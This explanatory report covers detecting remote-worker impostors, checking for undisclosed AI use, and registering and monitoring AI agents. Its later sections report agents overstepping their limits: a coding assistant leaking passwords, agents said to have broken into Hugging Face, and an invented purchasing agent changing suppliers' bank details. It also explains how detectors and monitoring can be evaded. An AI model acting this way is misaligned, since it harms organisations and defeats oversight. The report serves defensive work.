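An employee who had just moved house could have produced several of these entries. The two devices together are harder to explain, because one lets someone elsewhere operate the laptop and the other could let that person appear on its camera. Huntress stresses that the capture device alone proves nothing. People also use capture devices to connect a better camera.

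The investigators again looked for evidence about identity. The user had downloaded a portrait from a file-sharing site minutes after an unknown person uploaded it. A reverse image search showed that the portrait was an altered photograph from another person's GitHub profile. The user had also checked the laptop's public IP address just before joining a video meeting. When Huntress reported its doubts, the employer said the worker had been reluctant to appear on camera and had refused to show the room.

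Huntress then searched its other clients' computers for the same two devices and found another case that nobody had reported to it. This employee worked in sales or marketing and had joined 13 days earlier. The browser records contained a VDO.Ninja screen-sharing link and a public web page listing links and passwords for weekly Zoom meetings. The identity documents had valid numbers, and their name, birth date and location matched a person whose police photograph was online, but the faces differed. The signatures also appeared to have been added digitally. The person in the police photograph is probably a victim of identity theft.

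That search is the best evidence that device records can reveal impostors before anyone suspects them. But its precision cannot be calculated, because Huntress does not report how many computers with these devices had honest users. Huntress also lists translation and pronunciation extensions among the software in this case. Those would be poor indicators elsewhere, because honest employees who work in a second language use them every day.

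### Linking recruitment records to later sign-ins

All of these investigations started after the worker had access. In April, Microsoft (2026) published guidance that starts earlier, following one suspected impostor through recruitment, onboarding and employment records. The guidance uses Workday as its example and draws on Microsoft's tracking of Jasper Sleet.

Before anyone is hired, Workday can log the requests an applicant's account makes while viewing vacancies, uploading a CV and submitting an application. Microsoft acknowledges that honest applicants make the same requests. Several outside accounts stood out because they made the same set of requests in a repeating pattern, from internet and email addresses that Microsoft had already linked to the group.

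The employer can then look for the same addresses in interview emails, video meetings and the electronic signature on the offer letter. After hiring, it checks where the recruit first signs in to Workday and sets up payroll. Every new employee sets up payroll, so only the origin of the change matters. Microsoft has also seen a spike in impossible-travel alerts for these recruits in their first months. It advises investigating such alerts closely when the account is searching for and downloading company files through an anonymous proxy.

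The method can reveal connections that separate departments would otherwise miss. For example, a recruiter who sees an application and an analyst who later sees a strange sign-in may not know that both came from the same address. The method could also stop an impostor before the company ships a laptop.

Its main weakness is that the searches Microsoft published mostly depend on a list of suspicious addresses, which the employer has to obtain and keep current. An impostor with a new address and email account would not match, and neither would a freelancer whom the cell pays to apply by hand from home. Employers without a good list can still compare the records from each stage, and ask about a recruit who applied, signed the offer and set up payroll from three countries far apart.

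Microsoft gives no figure for how many honest applicants its searches flag. Wrongly flagging someone is a serious risk at this stage because a rejected applicant may never learn the reason and so cannot correct the mistake. A match is better used to prompt a further identity check than to reject someone automatically.

### Which records deserve the most weight

No published study measures how often honest employees show each of these signs. The ranking below is therefore a judgement based on the cases above and on how easily an honest employee could explain each sign. A sign is specific if honest employees rarely show it. Intrusiveness refers to what the employer has to look at to find the sign. Whether the employer may lawfully look at it varies by country.

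| Indicator, from most to least specific | Specificity | Intrusiveness | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers' identity documents show the same physical damage | Very high | Moderate if human resources compares its own copies; high if investigators search personal files | Almost none, apart from a filing mistake |
| One phone approves logins for several people | High | Low | An administrator with several accounts |
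| Remote-control hardware together with a video capture device | High | Low | A technical hobbyist with a good camera |
| Sign-ins or payroll changes from an address linked to earlier impostors | High if the list is current | Moderate | A shared or reassigned address |
| Remote-control hardware alone | Moderate to high, depending on the role | Low | System administration, secret home working |
| Unapproved remote desktop software soon after delivery | Moderate | Low | Technical support |
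| Repeated use of several anonymising services | Moderate | Moderate | Privacy, travel, censorship |
| Payee's name differs from the employee's | Moderate | Moderate | A joint account or a married name |
| Frequent changes of bank account or address | Low to moderate | Moderate | A house move, a separation, a stolen account |
| Impossible travel | Low | Moderate | A VPN or a phone network abroad |
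| Activity outside expected hours | Low | Moderate to high | Caring duties, flexible work |
| Unrelated downloads, microphone tests | Very low | Low for software lists; high for browser history | Ordinary work and curiosity |

Less intrusive records can be more informative. Hardware records name devices and show nothing the employee wrote or read, yet they are more useful than a log of someone's daily hours. An employer can therefore start by checking hardware, software and login approvals for everyone in a role, and open browser history or stored files only when those checks give it a specific reason. Huntress followed roughly this order in the healthcare case, where it had the sign-in evidence before it found the documents.

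### What the records miss

The FBI reports that some workers have bought a separate laptop and used it to control the employer's. The connection from abroad can then end at the separate laptop, which the employer has no right or means to inspect. The work laptop may still record its link to that laptop, but it won't necessarily record any sign of the connection from abroad.

Workers can also use a second computer to hide AI use. If someone reads a chatbot's answer on a personal laptop and types it into the work laptop, the chatbot won't appear in the employer's software list. Some employers therefore monitor keystroke and mouse timing, though this helps more with determining how someone produced the work than who they are.

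Subcontracted freelancers are harder still to find. Suppose a company hires a contractor who claims to live in Lagos, and the impostor behind that name passes the job to a real programmer in Lagos. The sign-ins come from an ordinary home connection during local working hours, and nobody needs remote-control hardware. The records look consistent because the worker really is in the claimed location. They also look consistent when a facilitator uses their own name and sits at the laptop while someone else tells them what to type.

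Many contractors use their own computers, so the client has no hardware or software history for them. If they come through a staffing agency, the agency may also hold the payroll records. Microsoft considers staffing companies the easiest route in for North Korean workers, so clients often have the fewest records about the workers who most need checking. Clients can get more records by issuing a managed laptop for sensitive work or by requiring the agency to report changes of payee.

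Sign-in logs also leave gaps between logins. Agarwal and Jamodkar warn that some login sessions stay valid for long periods, even after a password change. A worker who signs in once from the right house and keeps the session open gives the employer few later sign-ins to examine. Requiring fresh logins more often gives the employer more chances to notice a change of place or device, but it also interrupts everyone else.

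## Judging whether work was done by undisclosed AI

A worker who copies a chatbot's answers from a second computer may leave nothing unusual in the employer's device and login records. But the employer can still examine the submitted text or code, look at how the worker produced it, and ask the worker to explain it. These checks mostly provide evidence of AI use, and AI use alone seldom helps to identify an impostor.

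### How text detectors work and how often they fail

AI-text detectors estimate how closely a passage resembles the output of a language model. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts them by method. The simplest use a language model to measure how predictable each word in the passage is. Language models favour likely words, so these detectors treat very predictable text as AI-written. "Zero-shot" detectors use word probabilities in more refined ways, such as by comparing the probabilities two models assign to the same words. Classifiers are trained on large collections of human and AI text to recognise the patterns typical of each.

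All of these methods measure style, so they can mistake plain or conventional English for AI writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early test in which seven detectors wrongly labeled more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false flags fell sharply.

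Current detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics wrote before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, RADAR flagged 88.3% and Log-rank flagged all of them. The test contained no AI text, so a low rate doesn't show that a detector can catch AI writing. Light rewording by native speakers also changed the results, raising one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowering another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the company has an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

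The best commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes first setting a limit on false positives and then checking which tools still work within it. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, met a 0.5% limit without losing accuracy. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

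But it missed many abstracts that AI had rewritten, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The rate also depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting. Vendors advertise much better figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) quotes Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, but an employer is more likely to receive a mixture of human and AI writing.

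Commercial detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram, a competing product, had labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human.

An employer's choices can make false flags more common. Both products have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and low-confidence results as AI use. Checking more documents per worker also makes a false flag more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human documents and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 documents for 63% of workers who never use AI. At Pangram's rate of 0.02%, that share falls to about 2%.

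Much workplace writing is also too short to judge. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone, which covers most chat messages and many emails. It also found that the same threshold produces very different false positive rates for different kinds of text, so a rate measured on news articles may not hold for project updates.

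A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector gives no evidence that anyone could check. A worker who denies using AI therefore has little to argue against. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

### Code detectors and stylistic markers

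Detecting AI in code is harder because a programmer may write most of a file and let an assistant fill in a few lines. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector for such cases. They adapted one small code model in two ways, training one version on human code and the other on AI code. Each version estimates the probability of every token (a word or symbol) given the code before it. The token's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates:

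score = log P(token, AI version) − log P(token, human version)

A positive score means the AI version assigned the token a higher probability than the human version did. Subtracting the human version's estimate matters because some code, such as a closing bracket, is predictable whoever writes it. The detector then combines the scores into a judgement about each line, block or file.

The best version caught 48.4% of files that contained AI code when the threshold was set to flag 1% of human files. It did well when AI had written the whole file and much worse when AI had filled gaps in human code. On a separate collection of code written jointly by people and AI, the best result was 19.1%. Xu and colleagues describe the figures from their own test files as an upper bound. *AICD Bench* (2026), which covers two million code samples from 77 AI models, likewise found that detectors do especially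 badly on mixed code and adapt poorly to unfamiliar programming languages and models.

The detector did better on false positives. Among 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022, it wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%. But the rate was about ten times higher for the worst-affected programming language, and the version that highlights single lines wrongly flagged 17.3% of lines. A manager may take highlighted lines for precise evidence when they are the least reliable output. When the researchers removed comments from the code, a simpler version's detection rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so results will vary with a team's commenting habits.

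Reviewers can also look for signs themselves. In March 2026 Microsoft listed some that it had found in malware by the North Korean group Coral Sleet or associated with AI-assisted code generally:

- green ticks and red crosses that mark success and failure
- chatty comments, such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed"
- long names that restate what a function obviously does
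- many small modules and layers that the program does not need
- several different names for the same thing

Microsoft meant the list for analysts who examine malicious code. It gives no figure for how often the signs appear in ordinary company code, where honest developers use the same assistants. Inconsistent names can also mean that several people wrote the code, which is normal in a shared project. The signs will become outdated as models change, and a team can instruct its assistant to avoid them.

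### Why AI use says little about identity

Suppose a detector were perfect. It would still only establish that AI helped with the work, and the employer would need to know how much more often impostors use AI than honest workers do. If every impostor uses it and so do 90% of honest developers, the likelihood ratio is:

1.00 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 10 are impostors. All 10 use AI, but so do 891 of the 990 honest developers. Finding out that someone in the group uses AI raises the chance that they are an impostor from 1.0% to 1.1%.

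Evidence that impostors depend heavily on AI cannot rescue the test, because the calculation already assumes that all of them use it. Only the honest workers' habits can change the result much:

| Honest workers who use AI | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Share of AI users who are impostors, if 1% of all workers are |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2% |
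| 1% | 100 | 50% |

A real detector with the average rates that Xu and colleagues measured would do no better. It would flag 48.4% of impostors' files and 43.7% of honest developers' files, again a ratio of 1.11. A clean result would lower the odds that the developer is an impostor by only about 8%.

Honest use of AI is very common in some companies. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This is a share of the code, not of the developers, and few employers use AI as much as a company that makes it. Still, a detector run on Anthropic's code would flag work by almost everyone. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had not written any code himself for more than two months. He is a real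 employee, and he announced this publicly.

The bottom rows of the table describe workplaces where AI use is rare, perhaps because a client forbids it. A reliable detection in such a workplace would justify a closer look at the worker's identity. But if one honest worker in ten ignores the ban, more than nine in ten of the workers flagged will be genuine employees who broke a rule.

### How the worker produced the work

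An employer can also look at how a document grew. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, studied records from 243 programmers and 1,447 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. No public collection contained examples of people pasting in a whole AI answer and lightly editing it, so the researchers simulated that behaviour.

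In the simulated cases, the largest burst of new text was typically 1,477 characters, compared with 242 when writers hardly used AI and 167 when they used it as a collaborator. A classifier trained on burst sizes, pauses and similar features found nearly all the simulated cases and misjudged at most 0.5% of the real ones, but it could not reliably tell ordinary collaboration with AI from mostly unaided work. The near-perfect result for pasted work is partly circular, as Davalos and Zhang acknowledge, because they defined the pattern they were detecting.

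Working habits have also changed since those sessions, when the programmers had autocomplete and a chatbot. A developer who now tells an agent to write several files will produce the sudden jumps that the classifier detects. The method is more useful for work that the client expects a person to compose, such as an analyst's opinion. Even there, a sudden block of text may come from dictation, a template or a draft written in another program.

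Retyping an AI answer at a natural pace would defeat a check that relies only on timing, but less careful copying can leave traces. Davalos and Zhang cite an earlier experiment that separated copied essays from original ones with 99% accuracy, because copiers typed in long runs, paused briefly and revised little. Detecting these typing patterns requires keystroke records, which privacy law may restrict. Detecting large pasted blocks requires only the time and size of each change, which many editors already save.

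Session length is weaker evidence. An agent can work through the night without a break, so very long sessions may be worth asking about. But honest employees leave computers logged in, and some now start an approved agent before they go home.

Typing speed can separate some agents from people. Davalos and Zhang analysed the keystrokes of students and writers, who typically left 110 to 180 milliseconds between keys. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports gaps of tens of milliseconds for the browsing agent Manus, a few milliseconds for Skyvern and Browser Use, and tenths of a millisecond for Claude when it typed at all. ChatGPT Agent and two others pasted the text.

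Pointer movement also helps identify agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that six agents could be told apart in controlled tasks, and that most of them used the keyboard far more than the mouse. Skyvern's mix of keystrokes and mouse movements resembled a person's, but the very short gaps between its keystrokes would still reveal it unless its operator slowed it down.

These experiments took place on websites, under conditions unlike office work. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) compared people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) with agents filling in forms and logging in to accounts. Removing the features that depended on the task lowered the detector's score by only about 1%, so the difference in mouse movement seems real. It is uncertain how many ordinary employees a detector would mistake for agents. People who use dictation, text-expansion shortcuts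 or a switch instead of a mouse are the most likely to be misidentified.

Detection tools can also mistake simple scripts for AI agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 12 people, three agents and three scripted bots on a shopping site. The agents often fell between the people and the bots, and two of the classifiers labelled more than 40 bot visits as agents. An employer using such a tool might accuse someone of running an undisclosed AI agent when they had only used a script to fill in a tedious form.

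Typing and pointer checks can find an agent that operates a browser under an employee's name, but not one that works through a command line without using the mouse. They also don't help detect a human impostor, who types like anyone else.

### Asking the worker to explain it

Another approach is to ask the worker about the work. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) tested this by having an AI examiner question 247 students about programs they had submitted for a university operating systems course. The students were allowed to use AI to write the programs. Each student had 16 minutes in a recorded room to type answers to three questions about particular lines. The examiner might ask what the program would do with a different input, or how a change would alter its behaviour. It made the next question harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one.

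A separate AI grader scored the answers without direct access to the code, and another scored the code without seeing the answers. The two scores were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), so students with good code were no better at explaining it. The answer scores did rise with overall grades (a correlation of 0.42), which suggests that the questions measured real understanding, though they may also have favoured students who write well under pressure.

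Two students show how this differs from judging style. One had submitted code that looked very much like machine output, with the same pattern in four files and no traces of development. The student explained it step by step and scored 92. The other could not explain a command that ends a loop, wrongly said the loop kept running, and then said they had not written that line. The system referred the case to staff instead of deciding it.

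The study does not show how well questioning detects false authorship, because nobody knew for certain who had written each program. Human examiners also did not check the grades. People sometimes fail to explain work they did themselves. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners struggled to explain their own programs, even though the programs had passed automated tests. They therefore rated understanding separately from authorship, so that nervous students would not look like impostors. Employers can do the same, and can copy two other features of the exam. Students could choose between two languages, and they lost little credit for forgetting a variable's name.

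The test is also harder to apply to people who delegate openly. Cherny said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all AI-written. A developer working like that might not remember the details of any one of them. A fairer test would let the developer reread a change before explaining what it does, what could go wrong and why the team needed it.

Every version of this test is weaker if the worker is at home and can consult AI during it. A model that can see the code can usually explain it. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, describes overlays that show AI answers on a candidate's screen but stay hidden when the candidate shares it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) concedes that live coaching through a headset is "not fully preventable", and that neither a transcript nor a video would expose a fluent speaker who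 repeats the answers naturally.

Such coaching may be common. Fabric's *AI in Recruitment* reports that the company flagged cheating in 38.5% of 19,368 job interviews on its platform, and that 61% of those flagged scored above the pass mark. Fabric has a commercial interest in the problem, and an unknown number of its flags will be false. Built In reports that in a 2025 survey by the professional network Blind, 20% of American workers said they had secretly used AI in interviews. If honest applicants generally do this at the same rate, catching an applicant doing it raises the odds that they are an impostor by at most a factor of five. That is a reason to repeat the interview under better conditions.

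The conditions under which a worker is questioned matter more than how clever the questions are. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) recommends supervised rooms with secure computers for chat-based exams, because students could otherwise paste in AI answers. An employer could similarly meet the worker in person and have a colleague watch them change a recent piece of their work on a company computer. If they can't meet in person, questions about things outside the code are probably better than questions about the code itself. For example, a colleague might ask which approach the team abandoned, or what the client objected to on the last call. An impostor who shares meeting notes with an AI system could still answer these questions, and an honest worker may have forgotten the answers.

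### Does it matter who made good work?

A programmer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) said of code review that he did not much care whether AI wrote the code if it works and looks good. This is a reasonable view for a lot of work. An employer that supplies an AI assistant and tests the results has little reason to ask whether a person or the assistant wrote each line. A false identity still matters when the work is excellent, because the impostor has access to the employer's systems.

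Confidentiality is the strongest reason to care about undisclosed AI when the worker is genuine. To get a useful answer, a worker may have to give an outside AI service the client's code, figures or plans. Even if the finished work is flawless, the client's information may have gone somewhere the contract forbids, and inspecting the work would not reveal that.

The next concern is accountability, since a worker who says the code works may only have run it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected accounts of how scientists check AI-written code. About 53% described running it to check for errors, 19% described reading it and 3% mentioned a set of automated tests. If code that nobody has read fails a year later, nobody can explain why. A worker who has read and tested the code can answer for it even if AI wrote the first draft, so this concern supports better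 checking more than a ban on AI.

Whether undisclosed AI use causes a licensing problem depends on the contract. A model may reproduce code that somebody else owns, so a freelancer who promised original work may unknowingly have broken that promise. American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a client that paid for exclusive rights may receive weaker rights than it expected. These points matter greatly for a product the client will sell but hardly at all for an internal script.

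The security argument is weaker if it is only about flaws in the code, because people write insecure code too and a company needs to review both. Knowing which parts came from AI can still help. Another programmer in *Choose Your Own Adventure* said that a record of the AI conversation showed reviewers which sections to examine more closely. The risk is greater when an undisclosed agent has the worker's password, because a review of the finished code will not show what else the agent did.

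### Disclosure rules and records

Employers can deal with these concerns directly by requiring workers to disclose AI use and having the tools record it. Without a rule, disclosure is unlikely. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports on one profession whose readers might have expected to be told.

A workable rule names the approved tools, the kinds of information workers may enter into them, and the work that must be done without AI. It should avoid distinctions that nobody can check. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that academic reviewing cannot yet enforce a rule that lets AI polish a text but not write it. For most work it is simpler to allow both uses and ask workers to disclose either. Where a client is paying for someone's own judgement, the contract can require that person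 to explain the reasoning in a meeting.

Disclosure is unreliable when it depends on workers' memory. *Choose Your Own Adventure* reports that developers struggled to separate AI-generated code from their own once the two were mixed. The approved AI tool should therefore record each change as it makes it. A useful record contains the tool and model version, the files changed, the time, and the person who reviewed and accepted the result. The full conversation with the tool can stay in storage for cases that need it, since one developer thought reviewers would find it hard to follow.

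A company can answer a client's questions far better with such records than with a detector's score. If a model turns out to introduce a particular flaw, the company can find every file the model changed. If a client asks whether its data went to an outside service, the company can check which approved tools had access to it.

Records of AI use are less help in detecting impostors. An impostor can use the approved assistant, disclose it properly and leave a perfect record under a false name. An impostor who uses AI on a separate computer leaves no record, but neither does an honest programmer who prefers to write code by hand. A missing record is therefore a reason to ask how the worker produced the work, particularly if a large finished block of it appeared at once. An honest worker can often answer with an earlier draft, a chat history or a demonstration.

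## Registering agents and monitoring what they do

A good record of AI-written code identifies the tool that wrote each file. Agents also send emails, open customer records and spend money, so an organisation needs to know which agent took each action and who authorised it. This is fairly easy when the agent is registered and has its own credentials. But an agent using an employee's account leaves records that look like the employee's own, so the organisation has to find it some other way.

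### Setting up a registered agent

Registration starts with a list of every agent in use, including those that employees run on their own laptops. Each entry should give the agent's purpose, the systems it may use, what it may do without approval, and a date for reviewing or closing it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the non-profit OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, recommends also recording the underlying model, its version and its capabilities, so that the organisation can set access according to risk. The agent's owner should review the entry whenever the model changes.

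Each agent also needs a named human owner. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) illustrates why with an invented case. A team in a hurry connects a purchasing agent to an existing service account (an account that software uses) with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no owner, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs. Real deployments take similar shortcuts. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised the common use of shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access.

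An agent's owner may also change jobs. SC Media's *The inheritance problem* (2026), an announcement for a vendor-sponsored webcast, describes an employee who builds an agent and then leaves, while the agent keeps every privilege it has accumulated. The checklist for departing staff should therefore include their agents, so that each one gets a new owner or is shut down.

The agent should have its own credentials, and they should expire quickly. A common shortcut is to give it an API key, a fixed string of characters that gives access to a service. NIST notes that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short-lived token (a signed digital pass) limits how long a thief could use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, which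 makes many stolen tokens useless.

An agent's access should match its task. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, suggests starting with the permissions of existing staff roles, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. A narrow task may require less access than that. An expenses clerk can see everybody's claims, but an agent that files one employee's claims needs only that employee's. Agents that serve a whole team need more care because their users may have different permissions. South found no widely used protocol for shared agents and recommends matching an agent's access to that of the people who will read its output. In a team chat, that means the agent should have access only to what every member may see.

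An agent should lose its access when its task ends. South distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from removing its identity. An agent whose tokens no longer work may still have an account that other systems trust, and somebody could reactivate that account. When an agent is no longer needed, the organisation should delete its identity everywhere and transfer or close anything it owns.

### An agent that books expenses

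Delegated authorisation lets an agent act for a person without pretending to be that person. Suppose an employee, Amina, asks an expenses agent to claim an £84 train fare:

1. Amina signs in to the company's login service herself and allows the agent to create expense claims for her. She does not give it her password, and the permission does not cover approving claims or changing bank details.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the login service with its own credential.
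3. The login service issues a token that lasts ten minutes. One field, "sub" (subject), identifies Amina, and another, "act" (actor), identifies the agent. The token also specifies the expenses system and the permission to create claims.
4. The agent sends the claim and the token to a gateway in front of the expenses system. The gateway asks a separate policy service whether this agent may do this for Amina now.
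5. If the answer is yes, the expenses system creates the claim and the gateway logs both identities.
6. The token expires. Amina or an administrator can also withdraw her permission, which stops the agent from getting another token for her.

The agent could instead sign in with Amina's password. The claim would look the same, but the log would not:

| Log field | Agent uses its own credential | Agent uses Amina's password |
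|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 |
| Person | Amina | Amina |
| Agent | expenses-agent-07 | *(blank)* |
| Authority | Create claims, until 14:10 | Everything Amina's account can do |
| Action | Created claim: train fare, £84 | Created claim: train fare, £84 |

If the agent enters £840 by mistake, the finance team can use the first log to trace the error to the agent, suspend it and check its other claims while Amina keeps working. With the second log, Amina appears to have overclaimed by £756, and she has no easy way to show that she didn't. A dishonest employee with the same kind of log could also blame an agent that had never touched the claim. Stopping the agent would mean changing Amina's password, which may also have given the agent access to her email and payroll details.

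Even the first log does not show what Amina asked for, since she might have typed £840 herself. To find out, the company also needs a record of her instruction that neither she nor the agent can alter later. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging of agents' actions and intent among the questions they want industry to help answer. South describes one approach from online shopping. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's original instruction and the approval of a particular purchase each carry a digital signature.

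The policy service can also require Amina's approval for some claims, such as those above £200. The agent sends a request to her phone and waits. It is better to save these requests for unusual claims and let routine ones through under a fixed limit. NIST warns that people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. An approval given this way is little evidence that the person agreed to the action.

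Delegation becomes harder to control when one agent passes work to another. The expenses agent might ask a second agent to read the receipt, and that agent should get a narrower token for that receipt only. If Amina then withdraws her permission, the cancellation has to reach both agents. South calls this problem largely unsolved, especially where agents can create narrower tokens without contacting the original issuer. One safeguard is to limit how many times a token works, so that an agent with a five-action token can take at most five actions with it, even if the cancellation arrives late.

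### Ordinary tasks that go wrong

An agent can cause damage without a hostile motive. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables, which are shared program settings that often include passwords. It exposed live passwords and access tokens for human resources systems, and its later output acknowledged the leak. TechRadar tagged the story with the name of NordLayer's AI Scout, a commercial security product, so the account may come from a vendor with something to sell.

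The assistant had read entire configuration files repeatedly, across ten sessions. Udinmwen observes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so an employer can't rely on a single instruction to leave passwords alone. Keeping live passwords out of the places where the agent works is more dependable. An employer can also limit which systems the agent can reach, since a code reviewer, for example, seldom needs access to the human resources system. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can run code but reach little else.

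Monitoring alone might have missed this leak, because developers' programs read configuration files all day. The agent would also have appeared to succeed to anyone who checked only the finished review. Cisco Talos advises examining an agent's actions separately from its intentions, because an agent can destroy or expose data while completing its task. It suggests that a person or a second AI model judge risky actions before they happen, without considering whether they help achieve the goal. The second model can score each action and refer the worst to a person.

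The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to complete an assigned task. In an opinion article, *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) uses that intrusion to argue that traditional controls are not enough for software that holds legitimate credentials and improvises. Two incidents can't establish how often accidents happen compared with attacks, but they show that an organisation can suffer serious harm from an agent that nobody has turned against it. Looking only for malicious agents would therefore leave a large gap.

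### The state of standards and products

Much of what the expenses example needs already exists. South judged in October 2025 that current standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation. They work less well when agents cross between organisations, continue long after the user has gone, or serve several people at once. The main standards do different parts of the job:

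| Standard | Use for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Lets an agent act for a person without that person's password | Established; the newer version 2.1 was still a draft in February 2026 |
| SPIFFE | Gives software a short-lived cryptographic identity | Available; works best on infrastructure that one organisation controls |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and deletes accounts across systems | Established for people; the version for agents was a draft in October 2025 |
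| Rich Authorization Requests | Replaces broad permissions with detailed ones | Available |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the limits on an agent's authority from one step to the next | In development |
| Shared Signals Framework | Notifies connected systems when access should end | Available; work on consistent use continues |

NIST is developing practical guidance on how to combine them. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. In October, Booth (2026) published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The planned practice guide, with worked examples from a laboratory, had not yet been published in November. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity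 and Authorization*, summarised the comments and invited more. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

Other bodies are working on the same problems. In its March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that agents need detailed access decisions but identity systems are still maturing. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. One session covered how to trace what agents do under delegated authority. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. South raises a similar concern that records following an agent across many services can build a detailed profile of its user.

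Large vendors already sell products for registering and monitoring agents. South names Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta's equivalent among the systems meant to help companies discover, approve and audit agents much as they manage staff accounts. In 2025 these systems could work together only to a limited extent, so a company using several may need several registers. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* promises real-time enforcement and records fit for an audit.

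VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article presented by Cisco, argues that companies need to discover agents already running, tie their credentials to hardware, authorise individual actions and keep a continuous record. Cisco's Matt Caulfield says that companies spend weeks hiring a person, but "We hire agents in minutes." The comparison is fair, but it supports a sales pitch, so buyers should ask for a trial on their own systems, including a count of the agents the product misses and the ordinary programs it mistakes for agents.

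Some evidence suggests that customers are adopting the basic steps. Anthony (2026), in *Identity security for AI agents*, reports from an event held by the identity company SailPoint that businesses are moving towards named human owners for agents and "just-in-time" access, which an agent receives only when it needs it. People who attend such an event are probably more interested in the subject than most, so this report is weak evidence about companies in general.

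### Finding unregistered agents

A register contains only the agents that somebody reported or discovered. An employee may connect an agent without realising that it needs registering, or may want to avoid the paperwork. The following signs can help find it on the employee's account:

| Sign | Where to look | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new application has permission to use the account | The login service's list of application grants | A calendar or video-meeting tool |
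| Activity continues for hours without pauses | Logs of opened files, messages and records | Backup, synchronisation, a simple script |
| Several sessions do different work at once | Sign-in and session logs | A phone and a laptop, or several browser tabs |
| The account opens an unusually wide range of material | File and database access logs | An audit, a job change, a search tool building its index |

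Application grants are the best place to start. When an employee allows an outside application into their mailbox or files, the login service normally records the application, its permissions and the date. An administrator can compare these records with the register without opening any messages. The comparison will also turn up many ordinary applications. Those that can read all mail, send messages and keep working while the employee is offline deserve attention before those that can only see free slots in a calendar.

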